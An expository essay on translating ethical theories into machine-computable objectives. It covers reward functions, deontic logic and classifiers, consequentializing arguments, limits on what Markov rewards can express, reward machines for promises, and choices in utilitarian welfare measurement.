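# Translating Ethical Theories into Machine-Computable Objectives

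## What a moral theory must supply before a machine can use it

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, studies how to make artificial systems behave in morally acceptable ways. One of its oldest projects is to build programs that act or judge by a theory from moral philosophy. Philosophers state their theories in prose, with words such as "well-being", "duty" and "reasonable", but a program works on numbers, formulas and labels. Someone therefore has to translate the theory into a form such as a reward function, a set of formulas or a trained classifier. The result is an *encoding* of the theory. Two programmers who agree entirely about the theory can still write different encodings, and their machines may then act differently.

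The programmer does all the moral thinking. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, calls the result a "rather thin version" of the theory because it leaves out two things that matter a good deal to Kant. A machine built on his ethics follows rules that its designer found instead of finding them itself, and it does not follow them for the sake of the moral law.

### Four families of theory

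Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone it affects. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules and then judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone make acts right or wrong.

Deontologists hold that duties, rules and rights bind us whatever the results. Many of these duties are agent-relative, meaning they give each person her own aim (that I do not kill) rather than one everyone shares (that there be few killings).

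*Contractualists* ask which principles people could justify to one another. Scanlon looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject, and Rawls for those that people would accept under a suitably described social contract. Gauthier's related view, contractarianism, starts from self-interest. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its moral rules as those that rational, self-interested agents would agree to in a hypothetical bargain.

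Virtue ethicists begin with character. They hold that a good act expresses traits such as courage or benevolence, which older versions of the theory tie to human flourishing.

The four theories often agree about what to do. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) describes a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers. All four support her action, but for reasons that have little in common. A utilitarian finds that the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist cites a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist sees benevolence and courage. A contractualist could add that nobody can reasonably reject a principle of helping in such cases.

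### Three target formats

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward function* R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to moving from state s to s′ by action a. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

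Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, fit moral theories into this frame by putting a *choiceworthiness* function W(s, a, s′) where the reward function would stand. It states as a number how strongly the theory favours that step. The value of taking action a in state s is then the expected sum over all later steps,

Q(s, a) = E[W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …],

where W₀, W₁ and so on are the scores of successive steps under the agent's policy and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. Each theory also has a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it from 0 to 1, and the credences over all the theories sum to 1. When one theory has all the credence, W is an ordinary reward function.

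A designer who works in formal logic writes the theory's principles as formulas, often in deontic logic, which has operators for the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. She also describes the situation in formulas, and a reasoning program derives which acts are permissible. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this format transparent because one can trace a conclusion back to its premises. However, people must write down all the relevant information by hand.

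A classifier learns from cases that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, or placed on a scale, and then predicts the labels of new cases. The theory affects the classifier only through these labels. If a label is meant to record what one particular theory implies about the case, the example is a *theory-labelled judgment*.

Researchers have not used the theories equally. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines and found 15 deontological papers, 9 consequentialist ones, and none based on virtue ethics alone. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed reinforcement-learning papers published before January 2024. They counted 11 consequentialist papers, 12 deontological ones, 4 that drew on virtue ethics, and 13 that drew on the values of human experts. The consequentialist figure needs some caution, because most of the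 papers named no theory and the reviewers counted a paper as consequentialist when it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. Zhong and colleagues think consequentialism may be the most popular choice.

In their table of decision methods, Zhong and colleagues list 25 logic-based works, 5 that compute utilities from a theory, 6 that use reinforcement learning and 4 that use supervised learning, the method used to train classifiers. They meant their selection to be representative, not complete. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers using reinforcement learning most often put the ethics into the reward function (22 entries, compared with 8 for the policy).

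None of these three surveys gives contractualism its own category. Bench-Capon's treatment suggests why, since he lists Rawls and Scanlon under deontology, as two ways of finding the rules. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, does have separate scoring guides for Scanlon's theory and Gauthier's.

### What the designer has to fill in

Each format has four blanks, and a moral theory as philosophers write it seldom fills them all.

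| | Reward function | Formal logic | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the judgment | A number for every step | Obligatory, permitted or forbidden; sometimes a ranking | A label or grade for each training case |
| Description of the situation | Variables that make up the state | Facts and predicates | Text, or a list of features |
| Risk | Averages over probabilities | Explicit rules for uncertain cases | Whatever the labellers assumed |
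| Sequences of acts | A sum over steps | Formulas about time, events or plans | Usually one case at a time |

The hardest thing for a theory to supply is the number. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that W covers every state and action and that it is cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences matter as well as the order. They rely on the standard result that if a ranking of options, including gambles, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (conditions for consistent choice under risk), then numbers exist that represent it, and those numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit. But a deontologist who holds that lying is wrong has not said how many broken promises are as bad as one lie. It is also disputed whether every such theory can be written as a quantity at all.

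How a situation is described often determines which moral judgments a machine can make about it. Suppose John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed, tells her the truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a Kantian would call his act wrong. A machine whose variables record only what John said and whether Sally arrived cannot reproduce that judgment, because none of them represents his intention. Consequentialists face a similar problem. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of test environments for moral behaviour, notes that their theories presuppose an account of what is valuable and some way of measuring it. In practice, the measure changes with the example. Zhong and colleagues cite one system that counts deaths in life-or-death dilemmas but uses the severity of the consequences when the case is about lying.

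Some utilitarians judge a risky act by its actual consequences and others by its expected consequences. Bench-Capon treats the choice as open, but using an MDP means judging acts by their expected consequences. A rule against killing, meanwhile, does not by itself settle whether an act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone breaks it.

Sequences of actions cause trouble because philosophers mostly compare finished options. In the work on moral uncertainty that Ecoffet and Lehman build on, an option is a whole possible world, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent chooses small actions in sequence, and each action changes the choices it faces next. Bench-Capon gives a simple model of this, based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer an agent can play, which is pleasant, or work, which is not. An agent that played has no food in winter and must ask a worker for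 some, and it dies if the worker refuses. Play wins if only the pleasure of the first step counts, but it may lose over the whole year, depending on what the other agent does and on how much pleasure a life is worth.

Bench-Capon finds that a strict count of pleasure does not settle whether one should work, since a community might prefer a short and merry life to a long dull one. To get the expected verdict, that one should work, he adds Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory that puts food before self-fulfilment. The ranking that decides the case therefore comes from outside the hedonistic theory he started with, which is quite typical of how encodings are completed.

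### What a reward number stands for

Suppose all four blanks are full and the agent receives −2 for some act. It is still unclear what kind of moral claim the −2 makes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, take up this question with tools from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other normative theories presuppose. They distinguish four main classes of terms:

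- *Deontic* terms, such as right, wrong, required and forbidden, give a final verdict and do not come in degrees.
- *Evaluative* terms, such as good, bad and better, do come in degrees, and they allow a neutral point.
- *Fittingness* terms, such as appropriate and justified, apply to a response together with its grounds. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right; someone who makes the same donation to look good does not.
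- *Reasons* are facts that count for or against an act, with more or less weight.

A reason contributes to the verdict about what you ought to do, but it is not itself the verdict. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way, you ought to save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which is why you owe your friend an apology afterwards. Knoks and Slavkovik also mention terms of virtue and blame but set them aside as less directly relevant to machine ethics, though a virtue ethicist would presumably want to start with them.

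A single reward could represent how good or bad an act is, the weight of a reason for or against it, or whether it is forbidden. Knoks and Slavkovik reject the last reading because wrongness, unlike reward, does not come in degrees. On their account, an act is right if it belongs to the policy with the greatest total reward, so an act with a negative reward can still be right. They also object to the other two readings. If the reward is goodness, an act can be good in only one respect. If it is the weight of a reason, there is generally only one reason for or against each act, and considerations as different as promises and harms become numbers that can always be added. In the drowning case, a single net figure for saving the child would leave no trace of the promise. They think using several reward functions would partly solve this, because each could represent a different kind of reason.

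Knoks and Slavkovik extend their complaint to learned rewards. Noothigattu and colleagues taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts by inferring rewards from demonstrations of the desired play. The inferred reward for eating a ghost was about −0.97. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred numbers mix success at the game with the intended moral penalty, which leaves no principled basis for calling any act or policy moral or immoral.

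### Three levels of loss

A small case shows what can go missing. A runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can push one person in front of it, and that person dies; it can switch the trolley to a side track, where it kills two; or it can do nothing, and the five die. Ecoffet and Lehman use this arrangement, with a variable number of people on the main track, and call it the double trolley problem. If a utilitarian simply counts deaths, the scores are:

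| Option | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | −1 |
| Switch | 2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 5 | −5 |

Many deontologists would rank the options differently, because they distinguish harm that the agent causes from harm that it fails to prevent. Switching is attractive as a compromise, because utilitarians rank it second and many of their opponents consider it less grave than pushing.

An encoding can change a theory's verdicts. Suppose the programmer scores an outcome −1 if anyone dies and 0 otherwise. All three options then score −1, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them, even though a utilitarian would prefer pushing.

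A translation can also keep a theory's ranking of the options but change the gaps between them. Counting deaths gives scores of −1 for pushing, −2 for switching and −5 for doing nothing, so the second gap is three times the first. Scores of 0, −1 and −2 preserve the order but make the gaps equal. (Multiplying every score by ten, or adding a constant to each, would lose nothing as long as only one theory is in use.) The change can affect decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent must choose between two certain deaths and pulling a lever that leads to one death with probability 0.6 and to five with probability 0.4. By the death count, the lever's expected score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−5) = −2.6, which is worse than −2, so the agent should accept the two deaths. By the new scores, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, which is better than −1, so the agent pulls the lever.

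Strengths matter again when a designer adds up the scores of several theories, each weighted by its credence. The unit also matters then, and Ecoffet and Lehman warn that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight.

Finally, an encoding can keep a theory's verdicts and their strengths but lose the *reasons* for them. The scores −1, −2 and −5 suit a utilitarian who counts lost well-being and someone who thinks that each person has a claim to be saved and that claims add up equally well. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) makes a similar criticism of ETHICS, a well-known collection of moral test cases sorted by theory. It argues that the deontology items test whether a language model can obey certain rules, but followers of any of the theories can accept rules. Deontologists and rule utilitarians differ in how they select the rules, which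 the items do not test.

People disagree about whether this third loss matters. Bench-Capon asks only that a machine behave in a way we would call ethical in a human being, and by that standard nothing is missing. Knoks and Slavkovik want more, since a machine that can only report that it maximised the reward has not justified its decision to anyone. The loss also raises a practical worry, because scores, unlike reasons, do not carry over to new cases. Suppose the five people on the main track have a day left to live, while the other three have decades. The utilitarian who counts well-being now gives doing nothing a score close to zero and lets the trolley run. The believer in equal claims still gives it −5 and still pushes. A programmer who kept only the three original numbers cannot tell which of them the machine should follow.

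## Whether every moral theory can be written as a quantity to maximise

Philosophers were recasting deontological theories as maximising ones well before anyone trained a machine on moral theories. To *consequentialise* a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that reproduces its verdicts about which acts are right. An agent who always brings about the top-ranked available outcome then does what the theory permits. If every moral theory has such a ranking, each could in principle be written as a quantity to maximise.

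The method has to define an outcome broadly, as everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the act itself. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. A broken promise then counts as a bad outcome in itself.

An objective that only counts broken promises can give different verdicts from deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise scores −1, Abe should break his, because −1 is better than −2, but commonsense morality forbids it. Consequentialisers therefore give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Abe's ranking treats breaking one promise himself as worse than two other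 people breaking theirs.

Timing can matter as well. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises tomorrow only by breaking one today, and a moral theory forbids that too. His ranking of outcomes must then give extra weight to the promise he would break now, so the ranking changes from day to day. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes value that is relative to both agents and times, and recasts an absolute ban on lying as infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. A reward function can easily represent value relative to an agent, because it scores one agent's steps. Value relative to a time is harder to represent, because the agent adds up the rewards from all its steps. With a reward of −1 per broken promise and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, breaking one promise today contributes −1 and breaking two tomorrow contributes −1.8, so the agent breaks the one today.

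Dreier holds that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and that the two differ no more than Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Douglas Portmore, who has defended a similar claim, describes a general procedure that ranks the outcome of every permissible act above that of every impermissible alternative. Where the theory treats one act as morally better than another, the procedure ranks the better act's outcome higher to the same degree.

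### Brown's argument

Brown finds moral theories that no ranking fits, even though he tries to make the consequentialiser's task as easy as he can. He lets "the good" mean whatever we ought to maximise, and he requires the ranking to match only a theory's verdicts, not its explanations.

In his model an agent *i* faces a finite menu *A* of possible worlds, one for each act available. A moral theory picks out the set R*ᵢ*(*A*) of permissible worlds on that menu. A theory of the good ranks all possible worlds, and the ranking is complete (it compares any two worlds) and transitive (if z is at least as good as y, and y as x, then z is at least as good as x). The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking such that the permissible worlds are always those at the top of the menu. Brown proves that this holds when, and only when, the theory meets three conditions:

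- *Agent neutrality*: two agents with the same menu have the same permissible options.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu has at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, y is wrong on every menu that includes x.

A maximising theory meets these conditions. Its ranking is the same for every agent, every finite set of options has at least one that ranks highest, and if y ranks below x, it stays below x whatever else is available.

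For the other direction, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two worlds, counting y as at least as good as x whenever y is permissible on the menu {x, y}.

1. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one world in every pair is permissible, so the ranking is complete.
2. Suppose it were not transitive: y is at least as good as x, and z as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then on {x, z} only x is right, and by dominance z is wrong on {x, y, z}. If y were right on that larger menu, dominance would make z wrong on {y, z}, which contradicts the supposition. So y is wrong there too, and by the same reasoning so is x. That leaves a dilemma, which the theory does not allow.
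3. If x is right on a large menu, it must be permissible against each rival taken singly, or dominance would have made it wrong on the large menu. If x is wrong there, some y is right, and dominance makes x wrong on {x, y}. The permissible worlds are therefore exactly the top-ranked ones.
4. By agent neutrality, the same ranking serves everyone.

Abe's case violates agent neutrality. If Abe and Bert are each offered a choice between a world where only Abe breaks a promise and a world where Bert and Carl break theirs, Abe ought to choose the second and Bert the first. Brown admits that he has been slightly ungenerous, because his model lets any agent face any menu. If no two real agents ever face the same menu, no real case can violate agent neutrality.

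### Dilemmas, menus and generosity

Suppose a theory forbids breaking any promise, and an agent has made two promises that it cannot both keep. Whatever the agent does is wrong. A reward function can give both acts −1, but they are then equally good options and the agent may choose either, so the function does not capture the theory's verdict that both are wrong. Dreier responds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson instead proposes a cyclic ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that a better option always exists. A programmer who needs a single score for each option cannot use this ranking, because no three real numbers can be ordered in a cycle.

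Verdicts that change with the set of available options violate dominance. Brown's example is a *satisficing* utilitarian, who permits any option that produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best available option.

| | Well-being | Menu with a third option worth 120 | Menu with a third option worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | Right | Right |
| Option 2 | 80 | Wrong | Right |

When 120 is available, the threshold is 96 and option 2 falls short. When 120 is not available, the threshold drops to 80 and option 2 meets it. No fixed ranking can fit both menus, because it would have to put option 2 below option 1 for the first and level with it for the second.

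Morality also seems to let us do less than the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which you have two painkillers and need both to relieve a moderate pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Giving them away is better overall, and generous, but you may keep them. Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond duty. If the generous act gets a higher score, a maximiser must perform it, so it becomes a duty. If both acts get the same score, the scores don't distinguish the generous act from the other. Portmore's procedure has the same problem when there is only one ranking, because it ranks the better of two permissible acts higher, and a maximising theory forbids the lower-ranked act.

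Consequentialisers usually reply with two rankings, and forbid an act only if some alternative beats it on both. In the version called Schefflerian utilitarianism, one ranking counts only other people's well-being. The other counts everyone's, but multiplies the agent's by ten. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, the scores are:

| | Others only | Everyone, agent's share × 10 |
|---|---|---|
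| Keep both tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Give them away | 2 | 2 |

Neither option loses on both rankings, so both are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this theory as consequentialist but concedes that the multiplier of ten looks arbitrary. Brown objects that a related view with two rankings violates dominance. The dispute is partly about the word "consequentialism", but a designer who follows the proposal needs two reward functions and a rule for using them, and is no longer maximising one quantity.

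### What an index costs

Most cases that resist being written as a quantity to maximise can be handled by including whatever the verdict depends on in what is ranked. If the verdict depends on who is choosing, the ranking orders pairs of an outcome and an agent, such as this world with Abe as the agent. If it depends on which options are available, the ranking orders pairs of an option and the menu it belongs to.

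Brown objects that too many rankings now fit. Abe's choices reveal how he ranks worlds from his own position, and Bert's choices do the same for Bert, but no choice compares a world from Abe's position with one from Bert's. One can rearrange comparisons between the two positions freely without changing any verdict. There is then no one thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. This is a serious objection to a philosophical thesis, but an engineer can mostly ignore it because she only wants a reward function that works for her machine, even if others would work as well.

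The objection that the indexed ranking explains nothing should worry her more. With a full index, she can score an option 1 if the theory permits it on this menu and 0 if not. This reproduces every verdict of every theory that has no dilemmas, but only because she worked out the verdicts first. W. D. Ross argued similarly that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong. One can use the same trick to "Kantianise" utilitarianism, by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, but nobody would take this as evidence that utilitarians are Kantians.

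Portmore defends those who believe in their rankings. He argues that Abe ought to prefer keeping his own promise because he has a special responsibility for what he himself does, and that this is a reason for the ranking, not a device for getting the right answer. Someone taking this approach adjusts rankings and verdicts to each other until they cohere, and may end up rejecting some of the original theory's verdicts. Seth Lazar, more modestly, consequentialises his deontological theory only to apply decision theory to cases of imperfect information, which is close to what a machine's designer wants. But decisions in such cases depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Yes-or-no verdicts about outcomes known with certainty do not determine those amounts, so someone has to supply them.

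### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which preferences over risky prospects can be represented by numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these conditions to *histories*, an agent's sequences of observations and actions. Let A, B and C be lotteries over histories, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

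- *Completeness*: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

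Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected u.

Each condition excludes some recognisable moral view. Completeness fails for anyone who thinks that justice and mercy are sometimes incomparable, which is different from thinking them equally good. Independence fails for someone who would toss a coin to decide which of two equally needy patients gets the only kidney. If she is indifferent about which patient gets it, independence requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to one patient without a toss, but she thinks the toss is fairer.

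Continuity fails for an absolutist about killing. Let A be a small benefit, B no change, and C a killing, and consider a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The lottery is better than B at p = 1 and worse at any lower p, so no value of p makes the two equally good. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result by Hausner, which shows that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, and the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. The paper identifies a practical condition under which a single reward fails and a two-entry reward is necessary.

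If preferences do meet the four conditions, a reward always exists, provided it may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step t after a history h as

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The reward for each step is the change in utility it brings, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. But computing the reward requires remembering everything that has happened.

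### Rewards that see only the present step

Standard reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (the paths an agent takes through states and actions). For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

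"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. The moral demand to treat like cases alike has the same structure. Suppose an official sees two equally deserving applicants, one after the other, and may grant both requests or refuse both, but may not grant one and refuse the other. Let g₁ and f₁ be the rewards for granting and refusing the first request, and g₂ and f₂ those for the second, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies earn g₁ + g₂ and f₁ + f₂, and the two unfair ones earn g₁ + f₂ and f₁ + g₂. Each pair has the same total, g₁ + g₂ + f₁ + f₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unfair ones. A Markov reward fails here because it scores each decision alone, while the unfairness depends on how the two decisions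 compare.

Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward captured them. In nearly every setting, no reward captured some of the sets, and the share that could be captured fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

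How much this matters depends on what the reward is required to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that some Markov reward can make any given policy optimal, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. They think it is too weak to require only this, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments. The machine will usually end up with an imperfect policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. Moral theories are a further reason to require a correct ranking, because they distinguish small wrongs from grave ones.

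By this stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove three negative results. One is that a single reward can reproduce an agent's combined ordering over several rewards only when that ordering comes from a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities and concern for the worst-off, except in degenerate cases. Another is that a single reward cannot, in general, express caution. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. This preference is usually modelled by applying a curve to the total reward, so that further gains count for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can produce the curved total across all possible trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which its present state need not record.

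The remaining result concerns *modal* tasks, whose evaluation depends on what the agent could have done. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. This is close to the satisficer's problem, since her verdict on an option depends on what else is available. For any one known environment, some ordinary reward orders policies the same way as the modal task. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on possibilities makes no difference. A designer using an ordinary reward therefore has to list by hand the states from which return is possible, and do it again whenever the environment changes.

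### Why a promise needs memory

Suppose a care robot can visit Ann or Ben on Friday. Ben's need is slightly greater, so the robot should normally visit him, but if it promised Ann on Monday, it should visit her. The state on Friday records only the day and the robot's location, so a Markov reward has one number for visiting Ann and one for visiting Ben. Ann's number must be higher if the robot made the promise and Ben's must be higher if it made no promise, so no Markov reward on these states gives the right choice in both cases.

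Bowling and colleagues identify the general condition that the promise violates. For preferences to have a Markov reward they must meet, besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a fifth one called *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires that for any first step t and any continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t), the discount attached to that step, lies between 0 and 1. A first step can shrink the difference between two continuations or erase it, but it cannot reverse it. Promising does reverse it. Say that visiting Ann is worth 1 and visiting Ben 2, and that breaking a promise costs 3. With no promise, Ann's visit is 1 worse than Ben's. After the promise it is 2 better, which would need a γ of −2.

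*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the result and observes that giving up the Markov property makes the choices much richer. It adds that people have historically used rewards more for their computational advantages than for how much they can express.

One repair is to include the whole history in the state, which counts the past as part of the outcome. This works, but with ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and the agent will encounter almost none of them more than once. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with utilities that depend on the full history and looks for a smaller state that can replace that history.

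A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps only the part of the past that matters. It is a small diagram of nodes, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and the reward depends on the current node. The robot needs two nodes:

| Node | Event | Reward | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Promises Friday to Ann | 0 | Bound |
| Free | Visits Ann | 1 | Free |
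| Free | Visits Ben | 2 | Free |
| Bound | Visits Ann | 1 | Free |
| Bound | Visits Ben | −1 | Free |
| Bound | Ann releases it from the promise | 0 | Free |

If the agent's state includes the node, the reward is Markov again and ordinary training methods apply. However, this enlarges the state space. Two nodes double it, and ten promises that can each be open or closed multiply it by 1,024. If the robot should owe Ann an apology after letting her down, another node is needed.

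The designer must also settle matters that the duty to keep promises leaves open. With the numbers above, the robot can earn 2 without promising anything. If it promises, it can earn 2 only when Ann releases it, and otherwise at most 1, so it will learn never to promise unless Ann always releases it. The designer can add a reward for promising, but if it is too large, the robot will make promises just to collect it. Something must also detect the events, so someone must first decide, for example, whether the robot moves to "bound" when it tells Ann that it will try to come on Friday.

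## Measuring welfare for a utilitarian reward

Utilitarianism looks like the easiest theory to turn into a reward, because utilitarians already tell us to maximise a quantity. But a designer still has to say what the quantity is, with something like

U = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ aᵢcᵢmᵢ(sₜ)],

where mᵢ(sₜ) measures how well individual i fares in the state at step t, cᵢ converts that measure into units common to everyone, aᵢ is the weight that i's welfare gets, and γ is the discount factor. The inner sum covers whoever exists at step t. Utilitarians disagree about how to fill in nearly all of these symbols, and different settings can reverse the ranking of two acts. (Even the plain sum is optional, since some formulas favour the worse off.)

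### What welfare is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that it consists of several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, which may benefit people who neither want nor enjoy them.

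Suppose an elderly novelist asks her care robot what the critics said about her last book. They hated it, and she wants the truth. If a comforting lie would give her 5 units of pleasure and the truth would give her 1, a hedonistic reward favours lying. A reward based on satisfying desires favours the truth if her wish to know is the strongest desire at stake. A reward based on an objective list of goods also favours the truth if the list gives enough weight to knowledge.

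The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, which suggests multiplying the two. Critics respond by imagining an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure for as long as you like. If a good human life has an intensity of 100 for 80 years and the oyster's life has an intensity of 0.01, the oyster's total matches the human's after 800,000 years and exceeds it after that. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are worth more than any amount of others. A designer who agrees with Mill needs a reward with two entries, for the same reason that the absolutist about killing does.

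Economists turned to desires largely because choices reveal them, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But more desires can be satisfied without making anyone better off. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more every morning. A year of addiction adds 365 satisfied desires, so a machine rewarded for each one would earn more by handing out the drug.

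A desire theorist can avoid this problem by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. But these desires can rest on ignorance. A monk who grew up in a monastery may want to stay only because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. The theorist can respond by counting what the monk would want if he were fully informed. These changes make the theory more plausible but welfare harder to measure, because people's choices reveal the desires they have, not the ones they would have with better information.

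### Whose welfare counts, and in what units

A drone can fly straight across a game reserve or go around it. The direct route gives people 4 more units of welfare but frightens animals, which reduces their welfare by 10. If animals' welfare has the same weight as people's, the direct route scores −6 and the drone should go around. If animals' welfare has a tenth of the weight, the direct route scores +3.

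The conversion factor cᵢ raises an older dispute about comparing welfare between people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing *levels* of welfare (is Mia better off than Tom?) from comparing *differences* (would Mia gain more than Tom?). Utilitarians need only the differences. Suppose you have a spare concert ticket, and Mia and Tom each rate their evenings from 0 to 10. The ticket would raise Mia's rating from 2 to 5 and Tom's from 6 to 8, so if their points are worth the same, Mia should get it. But if Tom rates so sparingly that one of his points is worth two of hers, his gain equals 4 of her points and he should get it. Adding a constant to all of Tom's ratings wouldn't affect who should get the ticket, because his gain would stay the same.

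We cannot tell how Mia's and Tom's points compare from anything they do separately. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, each person's choices between gambles can show how large her own gains are relative to one another, but not relative to anyone else's. The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential critic of the idea that comparisons between people mean anything. Harsanyi answers that differences between people's utility functions have causes, including genes, education and experience. If R stands for all the characteristics that make a difference, one function V(A, R) gives the utility that anyone with those characteristics gets from position A. We know V only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from a very different background, but comparisons can be mistaken and still be meaningful.

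This is a good answer to Robbins, but the designer still has to estimate V. Her estimate also can't be separated from her moral views by observing the machine, because only the product aᵢcᵢ affects what it does. If the machine counts a cat's score at half, an observer can't tell whether the designer thought cats matter less or feel less.

### How much later steps count

Suppose one act gives someone 10 units of welfare at once and another gives her 3 units at each of five steps. Without discounting, the second act is better, by 15 to 10. With a discount factor, its value is 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + 3γ⁴:

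| γ | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 3 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 13.85 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 12.29 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 6.92 |

The ranking flips at a γ of about 0.8. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used all three of the table's γ values in one set of experiments on ethical rewards for drones, in *ME*. They chose the values by a mix of manual and automatic tuning, as engineers usually do, and gave no moral argument for them. Yet a harm ten steps ahead keeps 66% of its weight when γ is 0.96 and less than 1% when γ is 0.6.

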